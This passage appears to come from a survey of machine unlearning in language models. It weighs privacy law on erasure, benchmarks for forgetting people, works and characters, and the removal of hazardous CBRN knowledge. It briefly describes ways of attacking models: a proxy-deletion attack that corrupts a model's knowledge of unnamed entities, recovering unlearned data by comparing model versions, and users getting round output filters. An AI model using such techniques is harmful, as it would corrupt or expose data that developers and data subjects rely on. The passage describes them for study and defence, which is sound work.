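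The Court then limited the rule, because EU law forbids courts from making a platform monitor everything it stores. The message must remain essentially unchanged. The order must identify specific elements to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the original finding. Differences in wording must not require the platform to assess the content itself, so that it can rely on automated search tools.

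This sense of equivalence is narrower than the earlier definition, $F(q) = F(q')$. A court could probably order a platform to remove a French translation of a defamatory post. It is less clear that a court could order the removal of a post that describes the victim without naming her, because the platform would have to work out whom it means. Q2 also requires working out who is meant. The rule may come to cover such cases as software improves, since a current language model can match descriptions to people far more reliably than the search tools of 2019 could. But a court might still treat a machine's matching as an independent assessment.

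The ruling has limited force for Varga. It concerns defamation and platforms that store other people's posts, and it only permits national courts to issue such orders. If the police did investigate her, saying so is not defamation. The ruling's reasoning is still useful here because it applies to the message rather than the exact wording, but covers only rewordings that somebody can identify without fresh judgement.

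### Facts that reveal other facts

Night-shift rosters can reveal sensitive information indirectly, a problem the CJEU has considered in another context. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

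The GDPR restricts the processing of data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and of data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU rejected the reading that "concerning" requires a closer link than "revealing". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the restrictions also cover data likely to reveal sensitive information indirectly.

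This is the closest legal counterpart to deep unlearning because it gives a piece of information the same legal status as the conclusion people can draw from it. The Court also noted that publishing several items together makes the intrusion worse, because readers can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's private life.

The ruling applies only to the listed categories of data, which do not include police investigations, so it does not cover every premise from which a fact could be inferred. It also concerns publication by a public body, and nobody in the case had asked for erasure. The Court asked whether data are "capable of revealing" a person's orientation, which is a low standard, but did not say how probable an inference has to be. Wei and colleagues' definition, by contrast, requires someone to state a threshold.

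Varga does not need *OT* to show that the roster entry is her data, because the entry records where she was working that night. The ruling would help her more when she argues next that an apparently harmless entry deserves protection because of what people can infer from it.

The Court suggested that the commission could publish the interests of "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" without the name, since readers need to know about a conflict of interest but not whom an official lives with. Leaving out the name replaces a premise with a weaker statement that still serves the public purpose but blocks the inference. The earlier suggestion that a model keep "the police investigated members of staff" works the same way.

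The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer. But its right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the consumer, so a company can generally keep what it inferred or obtained elsewhere. The Act also excludes most information that is lawfully available to the public. Under the Act since 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, a point still disputed in Europe. Even so, Varga probably could not use the Act to make the developer delete a fact it took from a newspaper.

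### A person's public role

In *Google Spain*, the CJEU also held that a person's rights override, as a rule, both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information through her name. The balance can shift with the nature of the information, its sensitivity and, above all, the person's role in public life. In *OT*, the CJEU held that the public interest in information about officials varies with their rank, their powers and their control over public money. If Varga had been the laboratory's director, her request would be much weaker.

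By default, whoever wants to keep the link must justify keeping it. An evaluator who labels every doubtful question about a private individual "keep", because the public might be interested, shifts that burden to whoever wants the link removed.

Two later rulings are closer to her situation. One of the applicants in *GC and Others* (2019) had been under judicial investigation over the funding of a French political party, and the proceedings against him had ended in a discharge. Most of the articles Google listed dated from the start of the investigation and did not mention how it ended. The CJEU held that a search engine must assess such requests by considering factors including the seriousness of the alleged offence, the outcome, the time that has passed and the person's public role. If the links stay, the search engine must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current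 legal position, putting pages that report the outcome at the top.

That is a third option besides answering and refusing. Under it, a chatbot permitted to mention the investigation would also have to say that the police cleared Varga. The scope function $s(q)$ has no label for this, since "keep" only requires that the model still answer. A complete answer might help many people in her position more than a refusal, which can itself look suspicious.

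*TU and RE* (2022) requires a search engine to delist a page if someone shows that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not need a prior court judgment, and the search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself. If a model told users that the police had charged Varga, the claim would be false, and freedom of information would be a weak defence for its developer.

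The balance can also differ between controllers that hold the same fact. The Court noted in *Google Spain* that a newspaper may benefit from special rules for journalism that do not appear to cover a search engine. A chatbot resembles both. It writes its own sentences, as a newspaper does, but it also assembles a profile when a user types in a name, as a search engine does. The Court treated search engines more strictly mainly because they assemble such profiles.

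In practice the controller decides first whether to erase the data, and a regulator or court becomes involved only if the person complains. This arrangement may rely too much on controllers' judgement. *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, describes how 32 authorities examined controllers' handling of erasure. Their questionnaire was answered by 764 controllers, and the authorities rated overall compliance "average". They found seven recurring problems, including that some controllers misused the exceptions or were unsure how to apply them, and that some had trouble with the balancing tests.

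Each authority chose its own sample, and most were only gathering facts, so the results do not measure how common each failing is. They also concern ordinary organisations' records, but companies that struggle to weigh requests about a customer file are unlikely to find it easier with a model that holds information about millions of people. The law is also still developing. In February 2026, several cases on the right to erasure were pending before the CJEU, including one about a diocese's baptism register.

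### Whether a model contains personal data

These requirements apply to a model's parameters only if the parameters contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they do. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that parameters do not contain personal data. They say that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, and that a language model learns only how fragments of text correlate. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from people's data but no data about any of them.

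Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, give four replies:

1. The format is irrelevant. An MP3 file is unreadable to a human, but it can still contain personal data.
2. A user can query a model with someone's name and get personal data back, which is impossible with a statistical report.
3. Data do not have to be accurate to be personal.
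4. Experiments show that models store facts about people, because engineers can edit them.

The second reply seems the most persuasive because it identifies how a model differs from a table of averages. The fourth has little evidence behind it. Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". They deliberately used one very public fact to avoid exposing anyone. A reworded prompt still produced "Trump", so the experiment is better evidence of how poorly edits carry over to paraphrases than of the legal status of parameters.

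The EDPB took a middle position in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

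- that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data;
- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Under the EDPB's opinion, a model designed to give out personal data from its training when users ask about a specific person can never count as anonymous. Otherwise, the EDPB's test depends on how the particular model responds to queries and attacks. Nolte and colleagues go further than the EDPB when they read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data.

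The test depends on what people can get out of a model, so if suppression is thorough enough, a model that still contains Varga's data could legally count as not containing it. How thorough it must be depends on what counts as a reasonably likely means. Further training brought back some of the facts in Peleg and colleagues' Mistral model. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, but users who can only chat with one cannot. The same unlearning might therefore be enough for a hosted chatbot but not for a model with public weights.

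The dispute matters less for the chatbot's output. In *Google Spain*, the CJEU held that merely displaying personal data on a results page is processing, so a company whose chatbot tells users about the investigation is probably processing Varga's data, wherever the data came from. Under the Hamburg view, the company would not have to change the parameters, but it would still have to control the output.

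### What a company can be made to do

Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, survey what happens when a model's developer receives a valid request, and conclude that many of the GDPR's requirements are not yet technically achievable. The difficulties begin before any unlearning, because the developer has to examine the model itself to find out what it holds about Varga. Searching the training data is not enough, since the model may not have memorised what was there and may have inferred or invented things that were not.

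The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has suggested that a controller usually cannot identify a particular person within a model, and can refuse a request if it demonstrates this. Grasshoff and colleagues accept that the argument is reasonable under current law but call it a dangerous loophole. The CNIL's position looks too generous as a general rule, because even if a developer may be unable to find everything about Varga in the model, anyone can type in Q1 and see whether it answers.

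Opinions also differ on what the developer must do next. Some scholars argue that Article 17 entitles a person to demand complete retraining, because only that offers a proven guarantee. The CNIL would in principle let a developer refuse such a request because retraining costs so much. Approximate unlearning is a middle option, but it may leave traces and can degrade the model. It can also create a new privacy risk, because someone with access to the model from before and after unlearning can compare the two versions. Researchers have sometimes reconstructed the removed data this way.

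Output filters are cheaper, and Nolte and colleagues think they may be enough for some providers. Grasshoff and colleagues are more sceptical, because the data stay in the model and users have found ways around such filters. They see filters mainly as an emergency measure for when everything else would be disproportionate. The disagreement is over whether data must be removed or can just be suppressed. Article 17 requires erasure, and that wording favours removal. But the EDPB's test for anonymity depends on what people can obtain, so effective suppression may also be acceptable.

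Even a perfect deletion may not reach every copy of a model. Other companies adapt, combine and redistribute models, and Grasshoff and colleagues point out that each company usually knows only its immediate neighbours in the chain. They call the resulting derivatives "models in the dark". Varga could persuade one developer to remove the investigation while dozens of adapted copies still reveal it. The duty to inform other controllers was meant for such cases, but a developer cannot notify companies it does not know about.

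### Finding out which facts a model links to a person

To comply, a developer needs to know what the model holds about Varga. *What Should LLMs Forget* offers a way to measure this. It treats personal data as links between a person $h$, a property $p$ and a value $v$, such as (Varga, occupation, chemist), and counts a link as held if someone could recover it from the model.

Its dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, from occupation and spouse to criminal convictions. The method puts the true value and 100 wrong ones into the same sentence and checks which one the model finds most plausible for this person in particular. Let $\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$ be the negative log-likelihood of the sentence, which is high when the model finds it improbable. The score is

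$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is a generic subject, "this person", and $\tilde h$ ranges over lookalike names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket corrects for what the model would guess about anyone, and the second for what it might guess from the sound of a name. The paper sets $\alpha = 1$, however, and then the generic subject cancels out:

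$$s(h,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big] - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$$

The score therefore compares the real name only with its lookalikes. This is probably harmless, because what the model has learned about people in general affects the lookalikes too.

The experiment covered 15 models and 200 people, 100 prominent online and 100 obscure. It tested five properties (occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship), each in 11 wordings. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model ranked the true value first in 38.8% of cases for the prominent people and 22.4% for the obscure ones. Only three of the obscure people had no detectable link in that model, compared with 46 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model contains information about somebody like Varga.

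Those percentages come from a strict count, in which every wording that fails lowers the result. Under a lenient count, where one successful wording is enough, the Llama figure for prominent people rose above 80% for every property. The paper suggests that the lenient count may fit the GDPR better, because the law asks whether someone could obtain the data by reasonably likely means, and trying another wording is an obvious one. That seems right, and it matches the way Peleg and colleagues count a fact as revealed. But the lenient count also picks up more lucky guesses. If the model ranked 101 values at random and independently for each wording, the true one would come first at least once in about

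$$1 - \left(\tfrac{100}{101}\right)^{11} \approx 10\%$$

of cases. A developer that used it to build a forget set would therefore include some facts the model never learned, and Kim and colleagues found that such additions damage what the model knows about other people.

A more basic limitation for someone like Varga is that the method can test only facts the tester already knows. Wikidata is unlikely to record that the police once investigated a chemist, so she would have to give the developer a list of the facts she wants forgotten.

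## Deleting everything about one person or work

Varga may decide that removing the investigation is not enough and ask the developer to make the model forget her entirely. Her request would then contain little more than her name. *Opt-Out* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) calls this entity-level unlearning, where the model should forget everything about the target and keep the rest of its knowledge. The paper considers the standard case, in which no example belongs to both the set to forget and the set to keep.

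Varga doesn't have to list any facts when she asks a developer to delete everything about her, which makes the request look simpler than one about a single fact. The developer still has to decide which facts are hers, and many facts about her are also about someone else.

### Facts with two owners

Suppose Varga is married to Daniel Orr, a novelist who has made no deletion request. If the model forgets the marriage, it loses part of Orr's biography, but if it doesn't, anyone who asks about Orr's wife will get Varga's name. The marriage therefore belongs among both the facts to forget and the facts to keep, which contradicts the assumption that the two groups don't overlap.

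Let $(x, r, y)$ be a fact in which a relation $r$ joins $x$ to $y$, and let $e$ be the target. There are at least three possible rules:

- Subject rule: forget the fact if $x = e$.
- Mention rule: forget the fact if $x = e$ or $y = e$.
- Identification rule: forget only what leads from a description to $e$. The model may still answer questions that already name $e$.

The rules give different labels to Varga's questions:

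| Question | Subject rule | Mention rule | Identification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1. Did the police investigate Varga? | Keep | Forget | Keep |
| Q2. Which chemist did the police question? | Keep | Forget | Forget |
| Q3. Who worked the night shift? | Leave her out | Leave her out | Leave her out |
| Q4. Where did Varga study? | Forget | Forget | Keep |
| Q5. What happened at Harlow Bay? | Keep | Keep, without her | Keep, without her name |
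| Q8. Which orchestra does the violinist play in? | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The subject rule gives an absurd result. The subject of (police, investigated, Varga) is the police, so the model keeps the fact that troubles her most and forgets where she studied. Rewriting the relation with Varga first would reverse the label for Q1 even though the fact is the same, so the rule cannot be right. The marriage shows the same flaw, because the model would forget (Varga, spouse, Orr) but keep (Orr, spouse, Varga).

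The mention rule avoids this but removes more information about other people. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses one version of it, defining the forget set as every training example that contains the target's name. The paper acknowledges that this may miss examples that refer to the target only implicitly, but calls the result precise and free of noise. That is too optimistic when the target has a namesake, since a search for "Elena Varga" also collects concert reviews of the violinist with that name.

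The identification rule resembles a test in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), which masks the names in the Wikipedia articles of 60 people and checks whether the model can still name each person from the remaining clues. A model that failed to name Varga would protect her from strangers who know only about the accident, but not from an employer who types in her name, which is the kind of search that worried the court in *Google Spain*.

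The mention rule seems the best of the three if the model may keep a weaker statement about the other party. The model would forget that Orr is married to Varga but keep the fact that Orr is married. It should not keep "Orr's wife worked at Harlow Bay", because that describes Varga even though it doesn't name her.

How much a deletion harms the other person or thing involved also depends on who or what it is. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, give the example of Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. They want the model to forget the link between the two but keep everything else about Florence. This hardly harms the city, but a widower might suffer a good deal if his wife's family had her deleted. A rule about subjects or mentions gives no way to weigh his interest against theirs.

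### Blocking the name itself

A crude way to apply the mention rule is to stop the system from writing the name. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer" and "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and soon lifted the block on his name.

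Such a block affects everyone who shares the name. A teacher called Brian Hood could not get the chatbot to draft a letter signed with his name. The block can also let through an answer it was meant to stop, such as "Yes, they did" in reply to Q1, because the answer doesn't contain the name.

### Invented authors and famous people

Researchers who built the early tests of entity-level unlearning had to decide which questions belonged to which entity. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this by inventing the people. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, starting from details such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. The researchers trained models on all 200 authors and then asked for 2, 10 or 20 of them to be forgotten. Each question belongs to the author GPT-4 wrote it about, and the instructions required the question to include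 that author's full name.

The researchers tested what the model should keep with questions about the other invented authors, then real authors, then world facts, which they call a "gradient of relevance". Because they controlled the training, they could also compare each altered model with one that had never seen the forgotten authors.

TOFU has a clear boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep, mainly because the hard cases are missing. Its invented authors were not designed to be one another's spouses or teachers. A father who appears only as a profession in his child's biography has no biography of his own that forgetting the child could damage. Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they ask what forgetting would mean for former presidents and pop stars.

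For the *RWKU* benchmark, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia as the targets to be forgotten, so that ordinary models would already know them. The developer receives only each target's name and a short description. The benchmark has 13,131 questions and prompts about the targets and 11,379 about their neighbours, chosen from the links on each target's Wikipedia page.

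They argue that using people as targets makes the boundary clear. In their example, a model told to forget Stephen King should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. This is the mention rule, and it makes the model forget the author of a novel it was not asked to forget. They define neighbouring knowledge as closely related to the target but "not entirely contained" within it. That definition does not settle whether the model should forget who wrote *The Shining*, because the authorship is partly a fact about the novel.

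The table gives some of their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over 100 targets forgotten one at a time. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | Target | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Training on refusals | 33.1 | 67.4 |
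| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Gradient ascent on text the model wrote about the target | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Gradient ascent on the target's Wikipedia page | 41.4 | 68.1 |

Even the instruction, which changes no parameters, lowered the model's score on neighbouring questions by more than a third. The damage therefore cannot come only from clumsy training. A model told to forget King apparently also interprets the instruction too broadly.

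### What the neighbour questions leave out

Bushipaka and colleagues later criticised RWKU for choosing famous people as targets. They think this makes the test unrealistic, since deletion requests are more likely to come from people with a moderate presence online. They also point out that existing datasets cover either direct neighbours, such as a person's birthplace, or indirect ones, such as other people in the same profession, but not both. TOFU has only indirect neighbours and RWKU only direct ones. A dataset like TOFU would test whether a model made to forget Varga still knew other chemists, but not whether it still knew about Harlow Bay.

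Some datasets count a topic as a neighbour only if its Wikipedia page and the forgotten topic's page link to each other. Varchi's page links to Florence, but the page on Florence doesn't link back, so a test of a model made to forget Varchi leaves out questions about the city, even though it is directly connected with him.

Choi and colleagues use mutual links to choose neighbours in their dataset, ELUDe, which covers 20 popular entities. They had GPT-4o write as many questions as it could from each target's Wikipedia page, which gave 15,651 examples to forget. For each target they added ten neighbours, all people, and made retain questions from the neighbours' pages in the same way.

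Choosing neighbours whose pages mention the target almost guarantees shared facts. If two spouses have pages, their marriage can lead to a forget question from one page and a retain question from the other. Removing duplicate wordings would not catch this overlap, which Xu and colleagues list among the things benchmark builders need to check.

Including neighbours in training does help. When Choi and colleagues used NPO on a Llama model without any retained examples, its retain score fell from 51.2 to zero. With retained examples about neighbours and general instructions, the score was 46.6. The fall to zero exaggerates the damage, because the score combines six measures and becomes zero if the model fails any one of them completely. But accuracy on a broad set of other benchmarks also fell, from 64.7% to 37.5% without the retained examples and to 62.8% with them.

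The choice of neighbours to train on also affects forgetting. Bushipaka and colleagues extended a dataset of little-known people and found that models trained with either gradient difference or NPO forgot less when the retained examples covered indirect neighbours instead of direct ones. They recommend using both kinds and pairing each person's forget examples with retained examples about that person's neighbours.

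### A name is not a list of what the model knows

Before training, the developer has to turn the name of the person or work into a set of examples to forget, called the forget set. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites earlier evidence that many methods meant to forget an entity still behave as if deleting separate examples, and that the results depend heavily on the quality of the forget set.

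Kim and colleagues use the term "forget-set misalignment" for the mismatch in their experiment with partly memorised authors. They call omitting memorised facts "under unlearning" and including facts the model never learned "out-of-knowledge unlearning".

They explain both failures by gradient similarity, which also predicted how forgetting spread between the Enron records. Let $g_{\text{req}}$ be the average gradient for the requested facts, $g_{\text{omit}}$ the one for omitted facts about the same people, and $g_{\text{keep}}$ the one for facts about everyone else. After one small step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$, the loss on the omitted facts rises more than the loss on the facts to keep by about

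$$\eta\,\big(\langle g_{\text{req}}, g_{\text{omit}}\rangle - \langle g_{\text{req}}, g_{\text{keep}}\rangle\big)$$

This difference stayed near zero throughout unlearning. In the gradients, an author's omitted facts were no more closely connected to the requested ones than facts about strangers were.

When facts the model had never learned, with gradient $g_{\text{new}}$, made up half of the request, the rise in loss on the facts to keep was about

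$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{req}}, g_{\text{keep}}\rangle + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{keep}}\rangle$$

The second term was much larger. Kim and colleagues reason that the model has no specific memory of such facts for training to change, so training alters parameters that the model uses for other things. This would also help explain why, in RWKU, gradient ascent on text the model had written harmed neighbours less than training on Wikipedia pages. Jin and colleagues suggest that the pages contain much irrelevant material, while the model's own text is closer to what it remembers.

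An obvious remedy is to get the facts from the model itself. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) did this from the entity's name alone, by having the model write and answer questions about the entity. CONFS, the method Kim and colleagues propose, prompts the model for everything it can state about the target, splits the reply into single facts and prompts it again about each one for hidden details. It then discards facts that the model doesn't repeat consistently.

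CONFS treats a statement as memorised if the model repeats it reliably, even if it is false. This suits Varga, who would have more reason to object to a persistent false claim that the police charged her than to a true statement about her degree. But the method starts from her name, so it could miss her place on the night shift if the model recalls the roster only when asked about the shift. It could also confuse her with the violinist. A developer would need to add reversed questions and check which Varga each fact concerns.

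### Damage to entities that nobody named

Even with a complete and accurate list, deletion may affect things with no visible connection to the target. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, study superposition, their term for overlap between the internal representations of two entities, which need not be related in meaning. They measure the representations of both entities under the same prompts, correct for directions common to all entities, and compare them layer by layer. They count the pair as superposed if the cosine similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer.

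Forgetting one member of such a pair can weaken what the model knows about the other. Li and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit this to make a model get a company or a medical concept wrong. The attacker looks for obscure entities that overlap with the target, called proxies, and files legitimate requests to delete them. The developer carries out the requests, checks that the model has forgotten the proxies, and finds nothing wrong.

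The attack worked across three fields and two families of models, and it left unrelated knowledge largely intact. Attackers did not need access to the model's parameters, because they could look for overlaps in a related model. An honest request like Varga's could cause the same damage.

The affected entity is still clearly outside the request, so an evaluator would label questions about it "keep". But retain questions chosen through Wikipedia links or shared professions will usually leave it out. A developer should therefore choose some of the retain questions by looking at which representations overlap in the model. Li and colleagues look for these overlaps before unlearning, then repair the model's knowledge of the affected entities. This restored most of the damaged knowledge while keeping the requested entities suppressed.

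### Characters

A rights holder doesn't own everything that people know about a creative work. US copyright protects how a work expresses something, but not the ideas and facts in it. A model can therefore forget the sentences of a book at a novelist's request and still summarise the plot.

It is harder to decide what to delete when the target is a character. Bogen and colleagues consider a request to remove Spiderman from an image model. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures that someone finds would remove too little, since the model may still learn the character from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form would probably work, but it would remove far too much.

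The identification rule works especially badly here. People recognise Spiderman by a combination of features, nearly all of which he shares with other things. A request to forget him has to cover the combination but not the individual features, and deleting training examples does this poorly.

Bogen and colleagues give Mickey Mouse as a real example of under-inclusion. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some were personal photographs that happened to include Mickey, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Suppressing every similar output would block too much, because the law permits some parodies and a cartoon mouse is not necessarily Mickey.

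### Songs and books

For a song or a book, the words at least are fixed, so the target looks much easier to specify. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it is, using CleanSlate, a benchmark of 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100. In this benchmark, a rights holder names the work, and the developer has to find the text to train on.

The model should lose the ability to reproduce the requested works exactly but still answer 12,088 questions about their contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. A model counts as able to reproduce a work if, given 100 characters of it, the model assigns the next 100 a probability of at least 0.001.

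A work's words can be scattered across many places. In one training collection, lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents. Sources that repeat the song include a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. The words may also be older than the work. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, and about a fifth of the song matched text in a collection that predates the song. A developer who deleted every copy of the quoted lines would also delete part of the poem.

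Jha and colleagues tried to make each model forget 50 works. They built one kind of forget set with BM25, a standard keyword search, and another from the exact passages used in the test. They then applied three unlearning methods: SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO; UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that gives lower scores to the words to be forgotten; and RMU. The table shows results averaged over three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

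| Forget set | Method | Fall in reproducible passages, requested works (%) | Fall in reproducible passages, other works (%) | Change in accuracy on content questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −1.5 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.6 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −2.3 |
| Exact passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −9.6 |
| Exact passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | −2.6 |
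| Exact passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −1.2 |

Whenever the models stopped reproducing the requested works, they also lost most of their ability to reproduce the others. Knowing the exact passages did not help preserve that ability. Jha and colleagues conclude that none of the combinations was selective.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The retained training examples came from Wikipedia articles, so the models were not trained to keep other songs and books. Peleg and colleagues found that such contrasting examples matter a great deal, and including other songs might have narrowed the damage. Some of this loss is also probably harmless. Few people would complain if a model stopped reciting a second copyrighted song along with the first, but losing the text of Poe's poems or *The Communist Manifesto*, which anyone may copy, is harmful.

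The content questions are a better test of whether the models forgot more than the wording. With UNDIAL the loss was small, even when the model could no longer reproduce anything from the requested works. When the exact passages were used, SimNPO lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 21.9 points from 34.7%, so the model lost well over half of what it knew about the contents, while UNDIAL lowered it by 5.2 points. A developer can therefore stop a model from reciting a work and leave most of its knowledge of the work intact, but how much survives depends on both the method and the text the developer selects.

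## Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlike Varga or a novelist, a government worried about the Harlow Bay agent wants to remove a capability, so the model may still discuss the agent as long as its answers don't help anyone make it. This means that only some questions about the toxin are in scope for forgetting, and a question that never mentions it may be in scope too.

### A target defined by what people could do

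Developers usually define hazardous knowledge by uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people could get without it. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that adds materially to what public tools and research offer and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

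To measure uplift, testers have to say what the attacker is trying to do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recommends writing out a threat chain, from choosing an agent to producing and deploying it. Non-experts then play an attacker following that chain. Other testers may define the weapons differently, provided they specify them beforehand.

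The idea can be written as a difference in probability. Let $h$ be the harmful outcome and $A$ everything people can already find out, from libraries and from the model's other answers. The answer to a question $q$ then contributes

$$u(q \mid A) = P(h \mid A \cup \{q\}) - P(h \mid A)$$

An alarming fact may do almost nothing to help someone build a weapon if every library holds it. How much an answer helps also depends on the model's other answers. Suppose a weapon requires two pieces of information that nobody can get elsewhere. Neither answer helps without the other, but together they make the weapon possible, so an evaluator cannot score the two questions separately.

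The result also depends on who is asking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares several companies' policies, describes two thresholds at Anthropic. The non-novel weapons threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with some technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The novel weapons threshold covers help for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. An explanation of a standard laboratory technique might help the graduate a good deal but would not help the experts, who already know it.

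Anthropic applies these thresholds in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that the model does not pass the novel-weapons threshold, but concedes that if the wording is taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and many other models already give significant help to people working on such weapons. Anthropic also calls its wording for non-novel weapons a poor proxy and expects to revise it. The difficulty is probably that a model useful to biologists in general is also useful to the few who mean harm.

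Both thresholds classify models, so neither determines whether a model should answer a particular harmless question about biology. Amazon's evaluation comes closer, because experts wrote both safe and dangerous prompts for each chemical in one of its test sets, with accurate answers to the safe ones and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. This separates safe from dangerous questions about the same chemical, as Q6 and Q7 require, instead of separating safe from dangerous chemicals.

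### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

Engineers cannot recruit volunteers to play attackers after every training run, and nobody wants to publish truly dangerous questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute, the multiple-choice test used in several of the experiments described earlier. The paper lists 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The public biology set that later researchers use has 1,273 questions.

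Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general science, such as what mitochondria do. Red is directly hazardous, such as instructions for a weapon. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology. All their questions are yellow, because they looked for precursors, neighbours and components of red knowledge. They hoped that a model made to forget yellow knowledge would also lose red knowledge but keep green knowledge.

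Reviewers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to track more dangerous knowledge of the same kind. However, the 122 questions came from the same drafting process, so they cannot test for a danger that none of the authors considered.

The proxy can include harmless questions and miss hazardous ones. One of Liao and colleagues' in-scope examples is a question about how a bacterial secretion system differs from related structures, which a microbiology student might well ask. Another 345 of the 1,520 biology questions concern viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but doubt that the public would gain much from wide access to the information, though it might help a patient about to receive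 gene therapy.

The test can also miss steps that would help an attacker. It leaves out further material on releasing a pathogen, to avoid publishing anything sensitive, and does not cover the ordinary laboratory science that any project would need. The paper argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that inference depends on how well the test's topics cover what an attacker would need.

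Even a high score can mislead, because an altered model may get some questions right just by being good at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, showed three models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 32%. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

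Li and colleagues tried out the benchmark with CUT, a method that pushes a model's activations towards those of a novice in the chosen subject. On the Zephyr model, CUT brought accuracy on the biology questions close to chance and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points, much as RMU did in the tests by Ling and colleagues. Accuracy held up in college biology but fell sharply in introductory virology, much of which was presumably green under Li and colleagues' own scheme. Rinberg and colleagues later measured a similar loss on topics near the target.

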